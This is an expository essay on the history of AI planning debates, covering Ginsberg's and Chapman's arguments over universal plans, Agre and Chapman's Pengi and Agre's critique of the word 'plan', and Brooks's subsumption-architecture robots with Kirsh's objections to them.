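He also gave a less mathematical example, in which someone is trying to stack two blocks in a particular place and a baby keeps moving the first block while they fetch the second. After a few rounds, a person will do something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom. What they do may depend on whose baby it is. A table would need to already contain the right response to all such details.

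Ginsberg classified Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that sometimes gives the wrong action, and he thought this entirely reasonable for a video game. He objected that such an agent cannot improve its choice by thinking harder, and suggested that the ability to do so distinguishes cognitive behavior from other behavior.

### Chapman's reply

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the counting argument concerns arbitrary functions, and useful tasks are not arbitrary. The same reasoning would show that vision is impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because most of those images never occur and many of the rest can be treated alike. Chapman also argued that Pengi is not a function from sensor readings to actions. Its markers carry information from one moment to the next, so it can respond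 differently to the same screen.

Chapman also rejected the description of Pengi as reactive. Pengi is reactive in the broad sense that it acts without first building a plan, but it does more than respond to events. Agre estimated that it spent at least as much time attacking as dealing with crises.

To make his point, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in one day. It solves a more general version of the fruitcake problem, in which the program must copy any stack of lettered blocks it is shown. Blockhead puts one marker on the bottom block of the model stack and reads its letter. It then finds another block with the same letter, moves any blocks on top of it to the table and puts it in place. It moves that marker up one block and repeats this until it runs out of letters.

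Blockhead's central network has 152 gates. Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45!, or about 10^56, ways, and he reported that it acts correctly in all of them. It can do this because it ignores nearly everything about the arrangement. For example, when other blocks are on top of the one it needs, it doesn't matter which blocks they are.

Blockhead depends heavily on its visual system. Ginsberg had already complained that another solution to the fruitcake problem, by Nils Nilsson, relied on sensors invented for the purpose, including one that measured how much of "fruitcake" was already built. Chapman's visual operations are much more general. But Blockhead can find a block by its letter in a single step, which Chapman admitted was unrealistic, and like Pengi it reads the simulated world's data directly.

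Like Pengi, Blockhead has no stored objective, but it is more flexible. If someone replaces the model stack, Blockhead will build a different word without any rewiring. Its specification of success is therefore a separate, replaceable part, as in STRIPS, but it is on the table instead of in the program.

### Which tasks each argument covers

Blockhead handles the fruitcake example but not the one with the baby. Nothing in its network would lead it to carry two blocks at once or do anything about the child. Chapman conceded that Pengi was specific to its game, did not improve with practice and was blind in certain kinds of new situation. He thought that an ability to learn skills might fix all three limitations. He also said that Pengi's design is not good at solving problems, such as logical puzzles, and that Pengi was designed instead to "lead a life" among recurring opportunities.

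Later work supports both sides. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) objected that Ginsberg had treated the inputs as independent in his estimate. A world of N blocks has roughly N^N states, but Schoppers found that the size of actual universal plans grows only in proportion to N^3. Going from 9 blocks to 18 multiplies the number of states by about a hundred trillion, but the size of the plan by only eight. He attributed the saving to variables that can stand for whichever block is relevant at the moment. Agre wanted to do without variables, but deictic representation saves space in much the same way, because different objects are represented alike when they play the same role.

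For planning problems in general, Ginsberg was closer to the truth. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) proved in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* that universal plans cannot be both small and fast if they must find a solution whenever one exists. "Small" and "fast" mean that size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Dropping either requirement makes such plans possible. An enormous table can store the answer to every situation, or a compact program can work out a new plan at every step, which may take very long.

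So Ginsberg's argument applies to an agent that must be ready for any problem someone might pose, while Chapman's applies to an agent whose task has regularities that its builders have found. Neither argument settles a case such as chess, which Ginsberg mentioned because moving one piece by one square can completely change the best move. Counting all possible functions can't show how compactly one particular skill can be represented, so someone has to try representing it to find out. Ginsberg had no objection to preparing responses for all reasonably likely events. He said only that an agent must then either replan when something unlikely happens or accept permanent limits on what it can do.

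### Agre's later verdict

Agre (1997) came to doubt RA and Pengi for a different reason, concluding that both had kept a conventional assumption he had meant to escape. Each program has a view of its world from above, as if from infinitely far away, and acts on it through a single instrument, a cartoon hand in RA and the penguin in Pengi. The blocks in RA's world have their names written on them, so the program never has to work out which block a name refers to.

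In Pengi the problem was harder to see, because the program had a partly realistic model of attention and did not automatically register everything on the board. But it had no body and no real location. A person making breakfast faces one way and has a few things within reach, which determines most of what they need to attend to. Pengi could see the whole board, any part of which might matter at any time. The bees also moved partly at random, so it couldn't rely on things staying where it had left them. It constantly had to move its few markers to the right objects, and it could keep track of an individual bee only by following it across the screen.

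Pengi therefore "did not provide the clear-cut alternative that we had hoped", though Agre did not consider either program a failure. He attributed part of the difficulty to AI's vocabulary, which was so loose that almost any program could be described as planning. Vera and Simon had already argued in 1993 that Pengi was a traditional symbol system.

The verdict limits what Pengi can show about agents in the physical world, but it has less bearing on whether an agent needs a stored objective. Seeing the board from above made the game easier to represent without giving the network a way to score outcomes.

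### Plans as programs and plans as communication

Agre and Chapman never claimed that people do without plans. They thought Pengi itself might need one if Pengo got harder, perhaps to explain how to handle a tricky situation. *What are plans for?* is about what such a plan would be like.

Agre and Chapman reject the view that a plan is a program, written by a clever planner and carried out by a simple mechanism that checks only the conditions the planner listed. They argue that writing such plans quickly becomes intractable, that the plans must specify far too much, and that unpredictable events make them useless. They also argue that the mechanism can't connect the words in a plan to the objects in front of it unless every object is labeled, and that it will miss opportunities. A person going to the kitchen for a pen will stop if there is one on the desk outside the door, but the mechanism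 will keep going because no condition of its plan has failed.

In their own view, a plan is a piece of communication, like directions from a friend. In one sentence, Agre told three people who didn't know the area how to get from his flat in Boston to the subway. They were to cross Essex Street, go left up the hill and take the first right. He did not mention that Essex Street had no sign near that corner, that they would have to get around a fence, or that the entrance to a parking lot was not the "first right". All three arrived without difficulty. The directions could be short because the three people had common sense and could see where they were.

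The pair also studied videotapes of people playing cooperative arcade games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left at once. Sometimes there was no opening yet, and sometimes she first turned right to kill a monster that would otherwise have shot her in the back. If the only sensible turn was to the right, she might assume that her partner had said the wrong word and turn right without comment. Agre and Chapman say an observer would generally agree that she had carried out the instruction.

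Agre and Chapman suggest that using one's own plan is much like following someone else's. If so, Suchman's findings about people following the copier's instructions would extend to people following their own plans. But in Agre and Chapman's examples, too, the plan comes from another person, so the extension remains a hypothesis. In 1988 they had only begun to work on programs that could use plans in this way.

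Agre and Chapman's examples also depend heavily on objectives. The player who turns right when told "Turn left!" ignores the words to serve their purpose, and she can do so because both players want to survive and get through the maze. Agre and Chapman note that people using plans, unlike machines executing them, know more or less what they are doing and why. A program can execute instructions without knowing their purpose, but it would need some grasp of that purpose to interpret them as these players did. Pengi doesn't show how a program could have this grasp, because its builders didn't represent its purpose in the program.

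## Agre's account of why AI could not see alternatives to planning

Pengi came out of a longer attempt to change AI from within, which Agre described in a 1997 chapter, *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, after he had left computing for the social sciences. As a graduate student at MIT, he had struggled to find an original thesis topic. When he tried to work out how a machine might learn a concept from examples, he kept arriving at a solution other researchers had already found, a mathematical lattice that orders all possible definitions from general to specific. At the time he thought the subject allowed no other solution, but he later decided that AI's shared methods had made it look that way.

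### Notebooks of everyday routine

Agre had become preoccupied with planning, so he began collecting examples of it from his own life. He wrote down incidents from washing dishes or taking out the trash in as much detail as he could remember, and he named whatever seemed relevant to a technical question. A "hassle", for instance, was a small recurring trouble in a routine, such as silverware sliding into the garbage disposal. Once he had the name, he began noticing hassles in other activities without trying. He developed the method with Chapman and called it intermediation, because it worked best with names at an intermediate level of abstraction. He kept it up for a couple of years.

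In *The Structures of Everyday Life*, Agre (1985) told colleagues how he used a propane torch to burn cockroaches when he came home at night. He picked up the torch in the dark so that he could burn them before they scattered from the light. He couldn't see whether its knob was at Clean, On or Off, so he learned to turn it all the way to Off and then back one click. The next morning, while parking in a tight space, he found himself doing the same with the gear lever, pushing it all the way to Park and then back one place to Reverse. He explained the analogy with another lattice, in which both controls were instances of an abstract "discrete scale", and he supposed that his mind had stored the trick with that model.

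Three years later, he explained such stories differently. One winter morning he left his coat on a file cabinet outside his office, and it caught in the door when he tossed the door shut. The next day it happened again, but he knew at once what was wrong. On the third day he remembered the problem as he turned to go in, and on the fourth as he was putting the coat down. In his thesis, Agre treated this as a regularity in how a person and a place interact, in which the door matters as much as anything in his head. He called such regularities dynamics, and urged researchers to study them before inventing mental mechanisms.

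The thesis generalizes this into a contrast between mentalism and interactionism. Mentalism, for Agre, is any theorizing built on the metaphor of a mind inside and a world outside. Mentalist theorists usually explain what an agent does by putting things in its head, so if an agent must think about the world, they give it a model of the world. AI's vocabulary encourages this. "Search" used to mean something a person did, such as looking for tin-snips on a messy workbench, but in AI it came to mean a process inside a computer. Interactionism starts instead from what passes between an agent and its surroundings, as in conversation, improvisation or routine, and treats a process entirely inside the head as a special case. Agre did not deny that people have minds or that they sometimes sit and think.

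Agre's notebooks made him doubt that planning organizes ordinary life. In *Computation and Human Experience*, he rejects the view that activity is orderly because people construct and execute a representation of it. He thinks people continually decide afresh what to do, and that one day resembles another because their surroundings are stable and mostly benign. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he suggests that the planning view comes so naturally because people notice and discuss their problems but hardly notice the routine around them. He allows that this explanation may be a just-so story.

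The anecdotes are weak evidence for any of this. They come mostly from one observer, who by the end was looking for an alternative to planning. Agre admitted in the thesis that no list of stories could compel anyone to adopt a technical proposal, and said he included his to sharpen intuitions. His own change of mind supports this, because similar stories had fit a theory of mental models in 1985 and a theory of interaction in 1988.

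### A word that fits any behavior

Agre's colleagues mostly failed to make sense of these doubts rather than rejecting them, and his central diagnosis is about why. He argued that, in practice, AI researchers tried to build systems whose workings they could describe in words for human purposes, such as "reasoning", "learning" and "planning". Each word had a narrow technical meaning and a loose everyday one. In the technical sense, a plan is a data structure, such as the three-step plan that STRIPS produced, which a machine executes much as it would a computer program. In the everyday sense, people have a plan if their actions have any order or purpose. Researchers needed the technical meaning to write a program, but they also needed the everyday meaning to make the program seem an achievement.

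Blackwell (2025), in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, uses the names programmers give to functions and variables to illustrate the problem. These names don't affect what a compiled program does, so a researcher can call a function "thinking" no matter what it computes.

The double meaning of "plan" confuses disagreements about planning. Suppose a critic says that people wash dishes without a plan, meaning that they don't execute a stored program. An AI researcher is likely to hear a denial that any coherent process determines which plate comes next, which sounds absurd, or like behaviorism, the school of psychology that AI's founders had rebelled against. Since washing dishes has an order, the researcher can also divide it into steps, call them "primitive actions", and describe the person as executing a plan made of them. Agre argues that this description follows from how the field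 uses the word "plan", so it isn't a discovery about the person.

He traced the habit to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They rejected the extreme behaviorist view that behavior is a series of isolated responses to isolated stimuli. In Agre's account, they went to the opposite extreme by claiming that all organized behavior comes from executing Plans (their capitalization). A Plan was "any hierarchical process in the organism" that could control the order of a sequence of operations. A morning, for example, consists of dressing, eating breakfast and answering letters, each made up of smaller activities.

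The definition is broad, and the book never gives "process" a technical meaning. Agre notes that the three also described a Plan as "essentially the same as a program for a computer", and soon afterwards extended the term to a rough sketch of a course of action. Elsewhere in the book, a Plan is a simple feedback loop, or a tree diagram like those linguists draw for sentences. A thermostat has a Plan if a feedback loop is enough, but not if a Plan must be a program that lays out a course of action. Evidence that behavior is organized can then be mistaken for evidence that a stored program organizes it.

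Agre did not think anyone was trying to deceive. The looseness was also useful, because it let researchers take a technique from a program that tells stories and use it in one that diagnoses diseases.

Agre writes in his thesis that any phenomenon in human life can, if looked at right, be viewed as planning. This is true only if "planning" is meant loosely. In the narrow sense, planning means that people execute stored programs, and this claim predicts particular mistakes that an observer can look for, such as carrying on after the next step has become pointless. So the planning theory can be denied, as long as its defenders keep to the narrow meaning.

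Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, come close to doing what Agre described. They argue that Pengi and Brooks's robots are ordinary symbol systems. They define a symbol as a pattern that stands for something and that a system can compare with other patterns, so "the bee that is chasing me" counts as a symbol. But they broaden the word "symbol" rather than "plan", and they say that people and machines often act without planning. They also define their terms at the outset, so they are not equivocating. Their definition is so broad, though, that saying intelligent systems use symbols no longer distinguishes STRIPS from programs built as alternatives to it.

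Agre (1993) replied to their article in *The Symbolic Worldview*, and Clancey replied in *Situated Action*. Clancey objected that they had confused structures in the nervous system with the symbols people create and use in everyday life. Agre had similarly complained that AI tends to confuse representations with the things they represent.

### The same test for "goal"

Agre made this argument about planning, but it can be extended to objectives. In the narrow sense, a goal is something like a STRIPS goal statement or a utility function. In the loose sense, it is whatever a system's behavior seems to be for. The loose usage is at least as old as the wartime machines that inspired Miller's generation. One of these, a servomechanism, aimed a gun by continually sensing where the target was and pushing the gun in the direction needed to intercept it. Miller observed that one could describe this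 as pursuing a purpose. That is reasonable as an ascribed objective, but it does not imply that the machine would look for another way to hit the target if its motor jammed.

Vera and Simon hold that an agent acts purposively only if it represents its goals internally, at least in some rudimentary way. But the minimum they describe is a single rule linking a symbol for a situation to a symbol for a response. The robot vacuum cleaner's rule for sucking up dirt has this form, and it contains no goal apart from the response. So either the cleaner does not act purposively, or a rule can represent a goal just by producing useful behavior. If they mean the second, no counterexample can refute their claim, but it gives no reason to expect the cleaner to adapt if its designers changed the scoring.

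Anyone who claims that a system has an objective should therefore be able to say what evidence would count against the claim. Evidence against a stored objective would be behavior that stays the same when someone changes the stored goal, and evidence against an ascribed objective would be a wrong prediction. A fit to past behavior is weak evidence for an objective, because any behavior fits some utility function.

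Critics can also misuse the narrow meaning by concluding that if a program has no goal statement, its behavior isn't directed at anything. Agre wrote that sensible, goal-directed activity need not come from a plan.

### The demand for something better

AI researchers commonly told critics like Agre that if his alternative was so good, he should use it to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's, and then everybody would believe him. Agre disagreed. He thought a field needs room to examine its own methods, and that many useful criticisms would go unpublished if every paper had to end with a working system. He also thought AI researchers shifted between science and engineering. They made claims about knowledge or learning, but when someone argued that they had misunderstood these things, many replied that only performance mattered. He exempted Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's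 group at Carnegie Mellon from this criticism. Finally, if a critic did build something, others would describe it in the old terms, as a program that had knowledge and executed plans, so demanding a working alternative meant demanding that critics express their disagreement in the language they were disputing.

The last reply explains why a successful program might not settle a theoretical argument, but researchers still need to measure performance. Pengi wins equally often whether or not people describe it as planning, so comparing it with a planning program would have been informative even if both sides had kept disputing the terms. Agre partly accepted this, writing in his thesis that the final test of engineering proposals is whether they work, and that the planning view suggested machinery that didn't.

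### Critical technical practice

Agre proposed a critical technical practice, in which rigorous reflection on a field's ideas and methods becomes part of its everyday technical work. He said this requires a split identity, with one foot in design and the other in critique. A researcher who thinks a project rests on a false assumption should work out what trouble the assumption ought to cause, then look for that trouble in the technical work. If it is there, the researcher should treat it as a possible symptom of deeper confusion and let that guide what to build next. A researcher should also judge a colleague's project by how rigorously the colleague struggles with the difficulties inherent in its design, not by agreement with the beliefs behind it.

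Agre's thesis gives the example of designers who want to solve the general case of a problem. They almost always have to choose between unrealistically simple formulations and computations that are too long to be practical. They usually respond by looking for a better algorithm. Agre wanted researchers also to ask whether problems in everyday life really take that general form.

Agre's advice is weaker when the predicted trouble does not appear. He suggests asking why researchers have overlooked it, since vague language, notation or experimental design can hide it. He doesn't mention that the assumption may have been harmless, and critics who never consider that possibility will be as hard to refute as the planning theorists.

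Agre had once hoped for a clean break. He believed in revolutions, and thought that researchers could throw out mentalism along with everything built on it. He later decided that people trained in a field can no more shed its habits than he could decide to stop being American and start being Thai. He gave four reasons why alternatives are hard to build:

- Researchers have difficulty seeing all the assumptions behind their practices, including its metaphors and the conventions of its papers.
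- A new intuition is hard to turn into a new technical method.
- Other researchers can describe a new method in familiar terms and conclude that it is nothing new.
- A useful system needs many methods at once, and the established ones tend to pull the new one back toward the old way of working.

When AI researchers call an innovation nothing new, Agre expects them to be partly right, as he thought they were about Pengi. He and Terry Winograd, another dissident from AI, each argued in print that the other's alternatives were less technically novel than they sounded. Agre concluded that both were right and that this discredited neither project.

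### Military interest in reactive planning

Other researchers cited the first Pengi paper extensively, but Agre did not attribute this to its merits alone. The work coincided with a shift in US military strategy toward autonomous battlefield robots under the Strategic Computing Initiative. ARPA, the Pentagon's research funding agency, and the AI community soon agreed that they needed "autonomous agents" and "reactive planning". Agre and Chapman had little part in this. The term "reactive planning" is a good example of how AI researchers stretched their vocabulary, since a reactive system acts without first building a plan.

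Agre wondered whether changes in military thinking had influenced his work without his noticing, or had made his laboratory more tolerant of it, but said he could not know. A foundation that supported military research had paid for his first five years of graduate study, part of which he spent reading phenomenology. Defense money also supported Vera and Simon's article against situated action, so the source of funding does not reliably indicate which side a researcher took.

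### The reception of Agre's work

Blackwell, who worked as an AI engineer before becoming a professor at Cambridge, reports that critical technical practice has been widely influential in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. But he concedes that "we may not have reformed AI research", which was its original target. He now sees a deeper divide between people who make things and people who criticize them than between the sciences and the humanities, and he doubts that one person can realistically be both, as Agre's split identity requires. The two groups could collaborate instead, but Blackwell warns that one discipline may end up merely serving the other.

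Blackwell also applies the complaint about vocabulary to large language models, which he calls "purely imitative" at a technical level, and he dismisses "agentic AI" as a buzzword. "Purely imitative" is imprecise, because developers also train these models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards success whether or not the model imitates anyone.

In *Making AI Philosophical Again*, Masís (2014) credits Agre with exposing the philosophical metaphors hidden in technical work, but argues that Agre's attempt to build Heidegger's ideas into programs was bound to fail. Heidegger distinguished ontic matters, which are facts about particular beings, from ontological ones, which concern what it is for them to be at all. Masís claims that programming can only be ontic, because nothing anyone could program would be ontological. No program could count against this claim, so it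 fails the test that Agre applied to planning and gives no information about what machines will be able to do.

Masís also reports a more concrete objection from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose criticism of AI had influenced Agre. In 2007, Dreyfus said that Agre had understood Heidegger's account of everyday tools better than Dreyfus himself had, but he judged the resulting program, Pengi, a dead end. He objected that its builders had decided in advance what would be relevant and fixed the responses by rule, so Pengi exercised no skill and learned nothing. Unlike the argument from ontology, this objection leaves open what a program that did learn might achieve.

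## Brooks's robots and the rejection of stored goals

Pengi had no body and got its information about the world from the game's data. Brooks distrusted such setups because they make it easy for researchers to fool themselves about how well perception and movement will work. From late 1984 he built mobile robots at MIT and ran them in ordinary offices and laboratories, among people who weren't involved in the research. The robots are more convincing evidence than Pengi that a machine can act without a central planner. Their implications for objectives are less clear, because even the first robot, Allen, steered toward destinations it had selected.

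### Layers of simple machines

Brooks was reacting to robots like Shakey, which used the STRIPS planner. In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), he recalls that Shakey worked in specially prepared rooms. They were bare apart from large painted blocks and wedges, with dark baseboards so that the camera could find where the walls met the floor. Later robots kept the same sequence of sensing, updating a world model, planning and acting, and each pass could take one to five minutes or more. In a room with people, a plan could easily be out of date before the robot moved.

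Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided robot control by behavior. He first built a complete control system for one very simple behavior and debugged it thoroughly. He then added a second layer for a more demanding behavior, leaving the first unaltered and still running. He called the design a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one.

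Each layer consists of small modules that run in parallel. A module is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to its inputs. Brooks's version can also store data and wait for a set time. The Avoid module, for example, has four states. It waits until it has received both a force and a heading, combines them into a direction, checks whether the resulting movement would be large enough to act on, and if so sends a motor command. Then it returns to waiting.

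Fixed wires carry messages from one module to another. A new message overwrites the previous one, even if the receiving module has not yet used the earlier message, so messages often get lost. The modules share no memory, and no central module controls the others.

A higher layer influences a lower one by tapping into its wires. It can suppress an input, replacing the message on its way into a module with another, or inhibit an output, blocking the message without replacing it. In the later version that Brooks (1990) describes in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, each suppressing or inhibiting message works for only two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, so the higher layer has to keep sending messages to keep control. If it breaks down or has nothing to send, the lower layer takes over again almost at once.

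The 1986 paper lists eight levels of competence that Brooks meant to build up to. Level 0 is avoiding contact with objects, level 1 is wandering, level 2 is exploring, and level 3 is planning routes with a map. Level 6 is making and carrying out plans to change the world. At first, then, Brooks still intended his robots to plan, but he expected to add planning late, on top of layers that could work without it. In 1986 he had finished only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

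### Allen meets an obstacle

Allen was a cylinder about 17 inches across with a ring of twelve sonars, and most of its computing took place on a separate machine. Suppose that it is standing in a room with only its first layer running, and someone walks up to it. One module turns the sonar readings into a map of the obstacles around the robot. Another treats each obstacle as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds the forces:

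F = −Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the distance to the obstacle that sonar i has detected, and uᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing toward it. The minus sign makes the force point away. If F is large enough, a module called Runaway sends a command to turn in the direction of F and move. Another module, Collide, sends a halt message whenever something is directly ahead, whether or not the robot is moving. Two people could herd Allen through a doorway by walking toward the robot.

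The second layer makes Allen wander. It generates a random heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid treats this heading as a pull and adds it to F. Avoid's command then suppresses Runaway's. The table gives made-up numbers for a pull of strength 2 straight ahead and a box 30 degrees to the right, when the other eleven sonars detect nothing close enough to matter.

| Distance to the box | Push from the box | Sum, forward | Sum, to the left | Resulting direction |
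|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.25 | 1.78 | 0.13 | 4° to the left |
| 1 m | 1 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 24° to the left |
| 0.5 m | 4 | −1.46 | 2.00 | Backward and to the left |

The third layer makes Allen explore. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, the layer inhibits wandering and looks for open space. Brooks intended it to use cameras, but in 1986 it used the sonars and usually chose the most distant point in the room. A module called Pathplan receives that point as an angle to turn and a distance to travel. It sends headings to Avoid, and these suppress the random ones.

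Suppose that the chosen point is five meters straight ahead and that a box one meter away causes Allen to turn 24 degrees to the left. Pathplan did not command this turn and receives no signal about it from Avoid, but another module adds up the robot's movements as measured at the wheels. After one meter on the new course, Allen is 0.9 meters forward and 0.4 meters to the left of where it turned. The destination is now 4.1 meters forward and 0.4 meters to the right, so Pathplan sends a heading about 6 degrees to the right of the original course. The third layer therefore corrects for the lower layers' effects on the robot's path without any information about what triggered them.

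Allen ran for several hours without hitting anything, though Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. It sometimes got stuck. If a sonar error led it to choose a destination behind a wall, it approached until the pull of the destination roughly balanced the push of the wall, then stopped. After a few seconds the third layer detected that the robot was idle, dropped the destination and looked for another.

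Allen's steering can also be described in terms of energy. A force that falls with the square of the distance is the slope of an imaginary hill around each obstacle, and the heading tilts the whole landscape, so the robot always moves downhill. Brooks remarks that the summed force gives the direction of a minimum-energy path that another roboticist's method computes. An observer could therefore say that Allen's objective is to minimize energy, although none of its modules calculates an energy. The description is also useful because it predicts the failure at the wall, where Allen is in a hollow and cannot get out by moving downhill. A robot that planned with a map might have found a way around.

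### Giving Allen a different end

The fixed-rule robot vacuum cleaner and Pengi both kept behaving the same way when someone changed what counted as success. Whether Allen would do so too depends on which part of its behavior one wants to change.

Giving Pathplan a different angle and distance sends Allen to a different place without any rewiring. These two numbers represent a place, and Pathplan uses them as it steers, so they are a stored objective, though a very modest one. To make Allen head for another kind of place, such as the darkest corner, a designer would have to replace the modules that find open space and add a light sensor, but could leave Pathplan and everything below it unchanged.

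Making Allen approach people is harder. Reversing the sign of F would also attract it to walls and furniture, since its sonars do not distinguish them from people. Brooks's laboratory solved a similar problem in two toy cars, Tom and Jerry. Their builders added a third layer that attracted the cars to anything that moved, but left the halt reflex in place, so the cars chased things without running into them. The whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

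Allen's builders could make it ram people by adding one more wire to inhibit the halt message. The avoidance layer keeps working if the upper layers fail, but it has no protection against an upper layer wired to interfere with it.

So Allen stores its destination but not its other purposes. It is also not a maximizer in any interesting sense. Its third layer picks the farthest point it can find, but does not predict what will happen on the way or compare routes.

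### Herbert and Genghis

Herbert came closer to having no stored objective. Jonathan Connell, a member of Brooks's group, programmed it to wander around offices, take empty soda cans from people's desks and bring them to where it had started. According to *Intelligence without reason*, Herbert kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its behavior-producing modules did not send each other messages. Each module received sensor input, and a fixed priority order determined which one controlled the motors.

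The modules coordinated through the world, by sensing the effects of each other's actions. When a laser scanner detected something shaped like a can, one module drove the robot until its arm was in front of the object. That module did not signal to the arm that a can was there; the arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped. Once the arm had found the can with its own sensors, it lowered the hand so that the fingers were on either side. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed, and the arm drew back. The hand closed on anything that broke the beam, so the same thing happened if a person put a can in it.

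Herbert navigated by rules such as "when going south through a door, turn left", and the distance between its fingers determined which set of rules it used. It followed the outward rules when its hand was empty and the homeward rules when it held a can, so the can served as the record that it was time to go home. Herbert stored no location for home. If someone had carried it to another corridor, the rules would presumably have taken it somewhere else, and no module would have detected the mistake.

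*Intelligence without reason* reports that Herbert appeared to observers to plan paths and build maps, though it did neither. An observer who assumed only that it was collecting cans would have predicted most of its behavior, but might have been wrong about the corridor.

Genghis was a six-legged walking robot that weighed about a kilogram. Its builders added its abilities in eight layers. It could first stand, and then walk without using sensors. Next it adjusted to rough ground by measuring the forces on its legs, and lifted its legs higher when they met an obstacle. Later layers added a tilt sensor and whiskers. The last two layers detected people by their infrared radiation, made the robot walk only when someone was there, and turned it to follow them by changing how far the legs on each side swung back. No module specified a path for the body, and the robot had no central model of even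 a single leg.

| Robot | Control system | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | Three layers | Several hours without a collision |
| Herbert | 24 small processors; 15 behaviors for the arm alone | Found cans in tens of trials and picked them up over 100 times; did the whole job once |
| Genghis | 57 finite state machines | Walked over rough ground and followed cooperative people; no failure rate given |

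Herbert managed only one complete run, mainly because its chips worked loose in their sockets, on average within fifteen minutes. One success is too little evidence to judge how often its parts would have worked together on more reliable hardware. Brooks concedes that performance in this field is hard to evaluate, and complains that robotics and AI in general rely on demonstrations without control experiments. His own robots were also demonstrations, which show that the tasks can be done without a central model or planner, but not that a planner would have done them worse.

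Pattie Maes and Brooks also programmed a six-legged robot to learn to walk. Each leg's behaviors adjusted the conditions under which they became active, using negative feedback from a belly switch that detected falls. After about twenty trials per leg, over a minute or two, the robot reliably used the gait in which three legs lift while the other three support it. The robot used the switch's crude score only to adjust those conditions after a fall, never to predict which movement would keep it upright. A system can thus learn from a score without choosing its actions by expected score.

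### What Brooks rejected

Brooks stated his position on goals in *Intelligence without Representation*, written in 1986 and 1987 and published in 1991. He required a robot to maintain several goals and to change which ones it pursued as circumstances changed. Each layer, he wrote, has an "implicit purpose (or goal if you insist)". He denied that the robot needs an explicit representation of its goals from which some process selects its next action. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes a stronger passage, in which Brooks says that "there are no choices to be made" and that the state of the world largely determines the robot's action.

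An example from 1986 shows how a robot can have several goals without choosing among them. A robot that inspects railroad tracks should get off them when it hears a train, even if it has only ten ties left to check, and it must keep its balance as it leaves. A maximizer would compare the expected utility of finishing with that of leaving. In Brooks's design, the sound of the train would activate a layer that suppresses the inspection, while the lower layer that maintains balance kept running. Because the builders have made the comparison in advance, the robot responds quickly and, if they got it right, reliably, but it cannot make an exception they did not foresee.

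*Intelligence without reason* also says that Allen's third layer needed no explicit representations, which seems to conflict with the "goal specification" that Pathplan receives in the 1986 paper. The two statements are compatible only if "explicit representation" means more than a pair of numbers standing for a place. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh read Brooks this way. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), he observed that the robots were full of wires whose messages varied with things in the world. If that counts as representation, Brooks accepted representations too. Kirsh concluded that Brooks was really objecting to symbols, which a system can combine and reason about.

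On that reading, Brooks denies only that there is a goal statement like the one in STRIPS, or a central process that reads it. A robot could still store some other kind of objective, as his first one did.

### Kirsh's objection

Kirsh thought the more important question was how much people do without concepts. He defined having a concept as being able to recognize what different things have in common and apply it to other cases, including absent and imaginary ones. Someone with the concept of red can think that an apple they have never seen might be red. Kirsh understood Brooks and his colleagues to claim that 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts, and he agreed that a startling amount needs none.

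Kirsh's example of a task that suits Brooks's approach is a jigsaw puzzle. A player with a trained eye can judge whether a piece fits by looking at the piece and the gap. A correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player does not need to look ahead. In general, Kirsh argued, an agent can decide what to do by perception alone only if it has enough cues within view and a move that looks good now will not trap it later.

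He listed five kinds of activity that often fail this condition:

- dealing with other agents whose behavior one has to predict
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as future dangers
- taking a view other than one's own, as when following a recipe or advice
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot
- creative activity, including much of language

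Kirsh argues that something like Brooks's layers could not organize the whole task of making tea for guests. The cups, biscuits and water must match the number of people, who may be in another room. The items on the tray must be stable enough for the walk to the parlor, and early choices about where to put things limit the later ones. The layers could pour and stir once everything is laid out.

He also disputed the idea that reasoning with concepts is too slow for action. People choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds as they speak, and it is hard to see how they could do this without concepts of some kind. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Jordanous quotes, later used the term "representation-hungry" for tasks that concern distant, abstract or nonexistent things.

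The objection is about concepts, but it also implies a limit on goals. A robot cannot store the goal of having enough cups for everyone unless it can represent people it does not currently perceive. Bostrom allowed for this kind of limit when he made an exception to the orthogonality thesis for very simple systems. Herbert could not have had the final goal of maximizing soda cans in the universe, because it could not represent a can that was not in front of it. Its lack of such a goal is therefore weak evidence about systems that can represent absent things.

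### Brooks's answers

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks complains that after every talk someone would name a task his robots could not do and conclude that AI needed symbols after all. He replies that nobody dismisses a medical expert system because it cannot climb mountains, and that it is just as unfair to deny that elephants have intelligence worth studying because they do not play chess. This is a fair defense of a research program at an early stage, but a weaker one of Brooks's claim that the program will eventually cover everything.

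Brooks argued partly from evolution that AI should start with movement and sensing. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but people have had writing for only about 5,000 years. He inferred that language and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings. The inference is doubtful, since the time evolution took to produce an ability need not match the difficulty of engineering it. Language models have since learned to write programs and prove theorems without first learning to move around, which is evidence against the order Brooks recommended, though not against his view that perception and movement are hard.

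In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) had already questioned whether AI needed bodies. He argued that operating systems and databases are real environments in which researchers can study complete agents, and that experiments there take less money and effort than robot experiments.

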